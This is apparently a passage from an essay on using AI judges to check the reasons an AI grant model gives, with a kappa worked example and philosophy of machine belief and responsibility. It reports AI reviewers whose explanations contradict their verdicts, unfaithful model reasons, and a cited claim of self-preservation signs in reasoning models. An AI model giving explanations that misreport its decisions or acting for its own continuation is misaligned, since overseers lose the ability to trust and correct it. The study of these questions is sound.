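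A judge that agrees with itself isn't necessarily reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig combined these tests with others, such as asking a model to give an example of a concept and then check it. The models that agreed with themselves most across the tests also tended to repeat more of the medical mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier AI conversations. This pattern held across models but not across topics within a single model, so the evidence for it comes from a small number of models. Still, a programme that picks the most self-consistent model as its judge might not be picking the most accurate one.

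### Reviewers whose explanations contradict their verdicts

Asking an AI judge to explain its marks can change the marks. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a repair whenever the verdict was negative.

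On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26 per cent of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 59 per cent when it also had to explain, and 73 per cent when it had to offer a repair too. It also stopped accepting faulty programs, which it had done 2.4 per cent of the time. The added requests seem to have made it stricter but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. On the same tasks, asking for explanations made Mistral Small more lenient and had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

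Some of the explanations also contradicted the verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check for this, and it found 61 contradictions in its own reviews and 147 in Gemini's. In 93 per cent of the GPT-4o cases, the verdict rejected the program but the explanation described it as correct. In 88 per cent of the Gemini cases, the verdict accepted the program but the explanation described a fault in it.

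Jin and Chen report these as counts. The two prompts that asked for explanations produced roughly 2,900 reviews per model, so if GPT-4o checked them all, about 2 per cent of its own reviews and 5 per cent of Gemini's contradicted themselves. The rate among reviews with a full explanation could be higher, because the third prompt asked for one only after a rejection. Even a few per cent matters if a programme counts verdicts automatically and nobody reads the explanations. Someone could read a sample of explanations with the verdicts removed and guess each verdict. Where the guess is wrong, neither the verdict nor the explanation should count until a person has looked at the case.

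When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, they also often gave what Jin and Chen count as the wrong reason. Their explanations matched the recorded symptom at least 91 per cent of the time, but the recorded type of fault only 38 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. The symptoms are easy to match because they are broad categories, such as "incorrect output", that fit almost any complaint. The types of fault, however, can be too strict. In one example, a loop that counts digits stops at 12 when it should stop at 0. The explanation identifies the faulty condition and gives the correct one, but it counts as a misdiagnosis because it describes the fault as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

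### A working procedure

These results suggest a procedure that the grant programme could follow for any batch of reasons.

1. Write down what counts as a failure, with a few marked examples, before anyone sees the batch.
2. Remove the author's name, and any phrase that reveals it, from what both people and AI judges will read. If style still gives the author away, have someone rewrite a sample in a common style and check whether the marks change.
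3. Mark the reason before anyone knows whether the output was right. If the judges learn that the workshop closed, they may find the model's weak forecast more convincing than it was. The mark should stay fixed even if the output turns out to be wrong.
4. Use AI judges from different companies' model families, and leave out the model that wrote the reason.
5. Keep the judges apart, and have each AI judge mark each criterion in a separate request. A good impression on one criterion can otherwise raise its marks on the rest. Repeat some requests to see whether the marks are stable.
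6. Have people settle the disagreements, and also review a random sample of the cases on which the judges agreed.
7. Publish the agreement figures for each criterion and each model, along with the number of marks that the reviewers overturned.

The second step reduces bias for or against an author, but not a preference for a certain way of writing. The third prevents hindsight bias, but doesn't remove a judge's strong views on repair workshops. Using different model families makes a judge less likely to favour its own style. It is less effective against mistakes that the families share, so the sixth step includes cases on which the judges agreed.

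If a reason can be tested, the grant programme should test it before asking for more opinions. Jin and Chen had models propose a repair for each program they rejected, then ran the original and the repair, reversing the rejection if both worked and gave the same results. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections fell from 55 to 16 per cent on one set of tasks. Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the tests included those supplied with the tasks, which correct programs should already pass. A developer who has such tests hardly needs the AI judge's verdict. Similarly, the grant programme could search an application to test the claim that it lists no other income.

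### What 90 per cent agreement means

In Henselmans and colleagues' study of how models answer critical questions, two AI judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed. Only 18.2 per cent of the defences failed, so a judge that passed every defence without reading it would still agree 81.8 per cent of the time with one that flagged that share.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement the judges reached with the agreement they would reach by chance if each kept its own failure rate but assigned failures at random:

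κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

This illustrative calculation assumes that each judge flagged 18.2 per cent of the defences, although the study reports a combined rate that may already include corrections by human reviewers. By chance, both judges would flag the same defence 0.182 × 0.182 = 3.3 per cent of the time and both would pass it 0.818 × 0.818 = 66.9 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 70.2 per cent, and kappa is (0.896 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.702), or about 0.65.

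For 1,000 defences, the same assumptions give this table:

| | Second judge: failed | Second judge: passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: failed | 130 | 52 | 182 |
| First judge: passed | 52 | 766 | 818 |
| Total | 182 | 818 | 1,000 |

When one judge calls a defence a failure, the other agrees in 130 of 182 cases, or 71 per cent. For someone whose application depends on such a judgement, that figure is more informative than the raw agreement of 89.6 per cent. Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.65 counts as "substantial", but the cut-offs are arbitrary. Kappa also depends heavily on how common failures are. If each judge had flagged only 10 per cent of the defences, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.42.

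The overall figure also obscures how much the judges' disagreement varied by model. They differed on 29.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's defences and 30.3 per cent of Llama 3.3's, but on fewer than 5 per cent of any other model's. If each judge's failure rate for those two models matched the published one, kappa would be only about 0.4 for each model. These two models produced two-thirds of the failures, so the judges were least reliable on the defences that most affected the results. Some of the disagreement over Llama probably comes from the formatting problem that mixed its answers with its reasoning.

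Claude was also one of the judges. Henselmans and colleagues find it reassuring that GPT-5.4, the other judge, failed Claude's defences for insufficiency at essentially the same rate as Claude did. This is good evidence that Claude wasn't lenient with itself, but the two judges often disagreed about which of its defences were insufficient.

Agreement can also look higher when researchers count smaller units. The judges agreed on 99.1 per cent of individual marks, largely because most marks are for requirements that are almost always met, such as staying relevant. Readers therefore need to know what the percentage counts. The published rates for individual models imply about 300 disagreements, but the study reports 352. Henselmans and colleagues have released each judge's marks, so others can investigate the discrepancy.

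### When the judges agree and are wrong

Kappa can't detect a mistake that both judges make. People reviewed the 352 disagreements in that study but not the other 3,037 pairs of judgements. If both AI judges accepted a claim because it sounded plausible, no person would have checked it.

To estimate how often both judges accept a faulty reason, the programme can add reasons with known faults to the batch. It might take a sound reason for a rejection and change the income figure, or replace the evidence with a report that doesn't exist. If the two judges agree on 90 per cent of the batch but pass half the altered reasons, their agreement doesn't show that they are reliable. A person has to confirm that each planted fault is really a fault. Otherwise, a judge could lose marks for accepting a valid reason, such as that 11 is prime because neither 2 nor 3 divides it.

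## Whether these failures can be ascribed to a machine

After a panel agrees that a reason is faulty, someone still has to decide what the criticism applies to. Suppose the grant model writes to the repair workshop that the group has no other income, and a week later sends a second letter that mentions the group's membership fees. One of the members might call the letters inconsistent, call the model inconsistent, or blame the programme for sending both. The letters alone prove only the first of these criticisms.

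### The text, the system and the people who use it

Someone who criticises a text needs only the text and the facts of the case. Two spelling mistakes are too weak a reason for refusing a grant, and a remark about an unspecified "tone" is impossible to check, whether an official or a model wrote them. Texts can also conflict without anyone holding conflicting beliefs. Two railway timetables are inconsistent if one has the last train leaving at ten and the other has it leaving at eleven, even though timetables have no beliefs.

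A contradiction between two letters is grounds for criticising the system only if the system is still committed to what the first one said. A person normally would be, but a model may have nothing that carries a commitment from one letter to the next. The word "subjective" raises a similar problem, because "the project is unexciting" expresses a taste only if somebody has that taste. If nothing bores the model, the sentence may just echo the tastes of people whose writing it learned from.

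The programme's staff have commitments and a point of view, so criticising them raises no such doubts. But their mistake may differ from the fault in the text.

| Failure | Fault in the text | What the charge against the system assumes | What the staff may have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | Two statements conflict | The system is still committed to the earlier one | Sent both without comparing them |
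| Weak | The ground is false, irrelevant or insufficient | The system could have responded to better grounds | Used a model they hadn't tested on such cases |
| Subjective | It counts only given a certain taste or outlook | The system has a taste or outlook | Applied a contested value without announcing it |
| Uncheckable | Readers can't examine its truth or force | The system has evidence it hasn't shared | Withheld the records |

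An engineer can still call a model inconsistent and mean only that its outputs conflict. The dispute is about whether the word can mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

### Irrational, or outside rationality altogether

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. So before calling a model irrational for contradicting itself, one must show that it has beliefs.

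Carrying information isn't enough. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that some of a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true. If I imagine that I am a head chef, nothing is wrong with my imagining just because I'm not one. If I believe it, my belief is defective.
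2. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, gives its internal states only the job of helping to predict text.
3. So a model that has only been through pre-training has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world.
4. Further training can reward truthful answers, which can give those states the job of being true.
5. So some models that have had further training can have beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so norms of coherence apply to these models.

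The argument also explains why a model might be exempt from those norms. Text on the internet is full of contradictions, and a model whose only job is to match it has no reason to be coherent. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions. (Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera, or training text that someone has selected for its truth, could also give a model's states the job of being true.)

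The fourth step is the least secure. Human raters reward answers they think are true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, but they also reward answers they like. One could therefore say that the function of the states is to win approval, and that truth is only a means to it. This is the same objection as the one to pre-training in the second step. Training on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check would be a better case, because a wrong answer gets no reward even if people would like it.

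Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities it gives to every way of assenting, such as "yes" or "indeed". Calling this total as(p), and the matching total for dissent ds(p), the strength of belief, or credence, is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the grant model gives a probability of 0.54 to assenting that the workshop will close within a year, 0.18 to dissenting, and 0.28 to replies that avoid the question. Excluding the evasive replies, its credence is 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. If the same method gives a credence of 0.5 that the workshop will stay open all year, the two credences add up to 1.25 instead of 1. The model has then violated a norm of coherence, provided that it has beliefs. The formula can't establish that it has beliefs, because it would also produce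 a number for a model that merely predicts how such conversations continue. The formula also fails for a model that can lie, because the model's answers may not match its beliefs.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we can't infer how a model works from what its training rewards. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, but people still keep track of the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict well.

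Hofweber and colleagues could agree and still deny that this is belief, since a false state that predicted text well would be fulfilling its function. But the comparison with evolution complicates their argument. If a state's function is whatever selection rewarded, then the function of human beliefs is to help people reproduce, and truth is only a means to that for us too. Truth can instead be the function of human beliefs if being true was how they helped, but then it is harder to rule out the same for a text predictor.

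Herrmann and Levinstein instead propose four conditions that make an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: it separates true sentences from false ones reasonably well
- coherence: its verdicts on related sentences fit together
- uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects
- use: the model draws on it when producing its output

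Because coherence is one of the conditions for having beliefs, a very incoherent model may have no beliefs at all, and therefore no irrational ones. An assessor who collects hundreds of contradictions hasn't necessarily built a stronger case for irrationality.

Testing the last condition requires an experiment on the model's internals. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that reading information out of a model's internal activity shows only that the information is there, and that researchers must alter it to find out whether the model uses it. For example, when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. With the grant model, they could look for an internal state that represents the workshop as having other income, and alter it. If this changed what the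 model wrote about income in every letter, the model would have something like a belief about that income. If a letter contradicted that state, the fault would then be in the system as well as in the text.

Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no model has such states. In that case, they think it would probably not be useful to describe models as having beliefs.

### Meaning without understanding

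A reason can't be false unless it means something, and one might doubt that a program's output means anything. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550 on a scale of 1 to 1,000. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness, but she can't find the answer by examining the network.

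The two philosophers look outside the program for what gives its score meaning, for instance in the program's history. Programmers adjusted SmartCredit repeatedly until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given in millions of earlier cases. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to identify people's favourite films. If this history gives the score its meaning, the score can be wrong about Lucie even if SmartCredit understands nothing.

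This supports criticism of the text, but it doesn't yet show that the system has reasons. Lucie also asks what counted against her, and suggests her low income, some late card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank replies that no single step in the calculation means anything. If the bank is right, the score has a meaning, but no consideration led to it. Unlike SmartCredit, a language model puts considerations into words, which can be true or false. We still don't know whether those considerations helped produce the output.

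### Responding to reasons

Perhaps rational criticism can apply to any system that responds to reasons to some degree. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) takes a modest standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one altered situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it.

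As a functionalist, Sekatskaya defines mental states by the role they play, not by what they are made of. She argues that current models already show some responsiveness of this kind. Their instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless often conflict, as they would for someone reviewing a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles what to write, so a model has to weigh the considerations in each case. She thinks this responsiveness, together with signs of self-preservation, makes current reasoning models emergent agents.

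The grant model would meet the standard if it funded the workshop after being told that three local firms had promised money. It would meet the standard even if it responded to no other reason, including fraud or missing fire exits. Fischer and Ravizza themselves require more for moral responsibility, including a regular and understandable pattern of recognising reasons. The low standard is more useful for judging a particular weak reason, because an assessor can supply a better one and see whether the output changes.

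A change in the output still doesn't prove that the model recognised a reason. A smoke alarm goes off when there is a fire, but it doesn't take the smoke as a reason for people to leave. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, makes this sort of objection to methods that explain a system's decisions, such as those that give each feature of a case a weight. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons, and Graff argues that neither fits:

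1. On causal theories, the explanation cites states of the agent that involve taking something to count in favour of the action. It is unclear how the states of an opaque model could amount to that.
2. On interpretative theories, the explanation shows the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer accurately why the decision-maker thought it right, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. The models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.
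3. So these methods don't reveal a system's reasons, and causal explanation is a better description of what they provide.

For example, a chart might show that low income contributed heavily to the workshop's rejection, but it would not explain why low income should count against a group that wants a grant.

An interpretative theory requires an answer that is accurate about the decision-maker, and language models often give unfaithful reasons. A fluent answer is therefore not enough to remove Graff's second obstacle, though a defender of machine reasons could say it is. Graff's argument also covers only motivating reasons, so it leaves open whether low income is a good reason for the rejection.

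### Sampling and choosing

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure then picks one. If the grant model gave "fund" 70 per cent and "reject" 30 per cent, ten runs on the same application might produce three rejections. It is tempting to describe this as the model choosing differently on different occasions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it isn't, as part of a larger argument:

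1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and needs to be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models, and systems built in a similar way, have neither the states nor the ability.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

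Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer that reads 22 °C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning, not mistaken. To illustrate commitment, he says that someone who deceives another person has to answer for what happened, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure does not.

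Keshet is right that randomness adds nothing to agency. But some systems always pick the most probable next piece of text and involve no randomness, so his argument depends on the fourth step. To support that step, he describes how models learn to predict text and adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pre-training, but not of the later stage in which a model generates several answers and people rate them.

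Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model only predicts text on the grounds that its training rewarded prediction. They call this the redescription fallacy. The calculation that gives "fund" its 70 per cent could, in principle, be where the model weighs the considerations. Keshet replies that even if the calculation has the same structure as human deliberation, this doesn't make its states meaningful to the model or its outputs the model's own. For Sekatskaya, a state that plays the whole role of a belief is a belief. Keshet thinks more is required, but he gives no test for it that could persuade a functionalist.

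Keshet also points out that a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and elsewhere justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. One can test part of this by putting both passages in one prompt and asking the model to reconcile them. A good answer would show that the model can write a reconciliation, but Keshet would say that it still doesn't regard either passage as binding.

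His conclusion does not by itself rule out applying norms of rationality to models, since a small child can hold contradictory beliefs without being morally responsible for anything. But if models lack states that mean anything to them, they presumably lack beliefs too, and then Hofweber and colleagues' norms would not apply to them.

### An AI judge and the basis of its decisions

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues against AI judges on grounds that would hold even if they never made a mistake. It describes an imaginary "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict every word a human judge would write. An imaginary Martian makes the same predictions from the positions of particles.

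Suppose the Martian and the monster both rule that a man must pay another ten shillings, and he asks why. The Martian can say only that the particles were arranged so that such a ruling would have come out of the court's printer. The monster can only cite patterns of characters. Neither has tried to justify the payment. Either could still replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects a forecast to rest on more than causes and correlations.

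The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Legal decisions should rest on grounds that at least aim to justify them.
2. An AI system bases its decisions on correlations, and perhaps on causal inferences.
3. Correlations and causes don't aim to justify anything.
4. So an AI judge's decisions lack the right kind of basis, even if their wording is identical to a human judge's.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view, that an AI judge needs to give persuasive reasons for its decision, not explain how it reached it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary appeals. An American appeal judge who suspects that a trial judge favours the police asks whether the reasons in his opinion are sound, rather than investigating his motives.

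Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases several outcomes are defensible and none is right in advance. The outcome then gets part of its authority from the process that produced it. People can defend a process that decides on the basis of reasons, but not one that decides by patterns of characters and adds reasons afterwards. Volokh could require a human judge to confirm each justification, but that judge would then be deciding the case again, and the AI's decision would be redundant.

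This reply is somewhat persuasive for the grant programme, where opposite verdicts can both be defended well. Babic and colleagues also concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, which it shouldn't if only the quality of the written reasons counted. One could answer that a bribe matters because it corrupts the next decision too, and that there would be less reason to worry about this with an AI system whose decisions had passed many tests.

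The premise about correlations is more doubtful. Human decisions depend on the activity of brain cells, which isn't aimed at justifying anything either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that brain cells should be compared to the electricity in a computer's circuits, and conscious reasoning to the statistical process that runs on them. But the dispute is about whether a statistical process could also amount to weighing reasons, and calling the process "correlative" doesn't settle that. The argument explicitly covers only systems that work by correlation, so it wouldn't apply to one that did more.

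The argument also relies on the claim that an AI judge's written reasons have nothing to do with its decision. For a model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers, researchers can edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the written reasons helped produce the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the trace itself came from correlations, which brings the dispute back to the second premise.

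### Good performance and moral competence

A model may write excellent moral reasons without understanding any of them. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model understands the reasons it gives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows about her language, and performance, which is what she does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker may garble a sentence when she is tired, and a tourist may recite a perfect sentence from a phrasebook.

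In the moral case, performance is giving appropriate answers, and competence is the understanding that would normally lead to them. If the grant model rejects a building with no fire exit, with the stated reason that people could be trapped, its performance is good. It may have understood the danger, or it may have reproduced a sentence that often follows the words "no fire exit".

As with an unfaithful reason, the difference matters mainly for predicting what the model will do next. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, the group thinks evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

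Suppose an application comes from a repair stall in an open-air market and truthfully states that the stall has no fire exit. A model that had only learned to associate those words with danger would reject it, whereas one that responded to the danger itself would not reject it on that ground, because everyone can walk away. Haas and colleagues want evaluations that look for positive signs of competence as well as evaluations that try to expose imitation, and this case could be used to expose imitation.

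Several findings bear on the facsimile problem:

- Moral verdicts often change when someone rewords a case, which suggests that models respond to wording. But Millière and Buckner note that a competent system can also fail for reasons unrelated to the competence, as the tired speaker does.
- Models can usually defend their verdicts under critical questions, which is hard to do by repeating one memorised answer. But people have written a great many arguments about moral dilemmas, and a model could assemble a defence from them.
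- In Kilov and colleagues' unpublished stories, some models were worse than members of the public at finding the facts that mattered. New stories make memorisation less likely, but the models that did no worse could still have relied on familiar patterns.
- Freire and colleagues describe a model that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed its moves. This is good evidence that prediction can produce more than copying, but a board is much easier to represent than an obligation.

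The open-air stall wouldn't settle the matter either. A model might pass because its training text included a similar case, or fail because it misread "stall". Varied new cases, together with experiments on the model's internals, would make imitation a less plausible explanation. But imitation doesn't rule out understanding. Children learn to give reasons partly by copying adults, and nobody can say exactly when their copying becomes understanding.

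"Competence" also has no agreed meaning here. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Freire and colleagues define it as the ability to identify and evaluate relevant considerations and reach suitable judgements. They add that current models lack competence on a stronger definition that includes motivation and concern for others. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks use different definitions and therefore reach different conclusions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mainly check whether a model's judgements match people's. A model could do well on such tests by imitation alone.

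Freire and colleagues think the most serious problem is that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. This also makes it harder to call a model's reasons subjective. If the grant model's reasons appeal to self-reliance under one prompt and to need under another, each reason may depend on a particular outlook, but it is hard to say that either outlook is the model's.

### Who answers when someone objects

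The philosopher Robert Brandom offers a way to ask about commitment without first settling what goes on inside a model. *Making It Explicit* (1994) describes giving reasons as a social practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments. Someone who makes a claim becomes committed to it and to what follows from it, and others can ask what entitles her to make it. If her commitments conflict, she loses her entitlement to at least one of them and has to repair or withdraw what she said. She is committed even if she never felt that she was, because others will hold her to the claim.

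In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applied this standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments and challenged it by forcing the discussion into more heavily moral language and by stipulating a research finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. Muhammad concludes that people use such explanations as tools in giving and asking for reasons, but that the models are not yet clearly participants in that practice.

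One answer from one model is very little evidence, and deciding whether a withdrawal is "owned" takes much interpretation. The standard is still useful because applying it means examining what happens after a challenge. Suppose the workshop's members send proof of their membership fees, and the model replies that it withdraws its claim about their income. On Brandom's account, nobody should then use the claim against the workshop again, and someone should reconsider the rejection and check whether other groups lost grants because of the same mistake.

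The model may be able to do some of this within the conversation. But the next conversation normally starts without any trace of the withdrawal. Sekatskaya thinks the best candidate for a lasting subject in current systems is the single conversation, not the model as a whole. A commitment that ends with the conversation is of little use to an applicant whose letter arrives the next day. The programme could keep a record of withdrawn reasons and include it in every prompt, which would probably make the model's answers more consistent. Someone would still have to maintain the record, reopen the old cases and pay out any grants that were due.

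The programme therefore has to answer for the reason, because it used the reason to refuse someone money and only it can correct the mistake. An organisation also answers for letters its officials write, and an official can usually be questioned and disciplined too, but the programme can't pass the blame to the model. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but doesn't explain how to divide it. A sensible division would depend on who could have prevented the fault. The programme should answer for a rule it never published, an applicant for a forged bank statement, and the developer for a defect in reading figures, if it knew about the defect and concealed it.

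Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking for a justification of the decision rather than of the decision-maker. They imagine a queue for kidneys in which 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, are ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties. A patient in 57th place can object without knowing whether the algorithm has beliefs. The people who run the queue must show that either the result or the process is fair, and they are to blame if they can't. They might conceivably show this if they had drawn lots. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate this justification, because facts about past decisions can't determine which ethical principle to adopt.

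If people have to justify every decision, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection applies again, because they may as well make the decisions themselves. The programme can avoid some of this duplication by defending its rule once, in public, and having staff examine the cases in which the rule leaves room for judgement or an applicant objects. The model can still save them time by finding the relevant pages and drafting the letter. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi also warns that tired or overworked reviewers will be tempted to approve whatever text the system has produced. An official can guard against this by writing down her own reason before she reads the model's draft, and she shouldn't sign the letter if she can't think of one.
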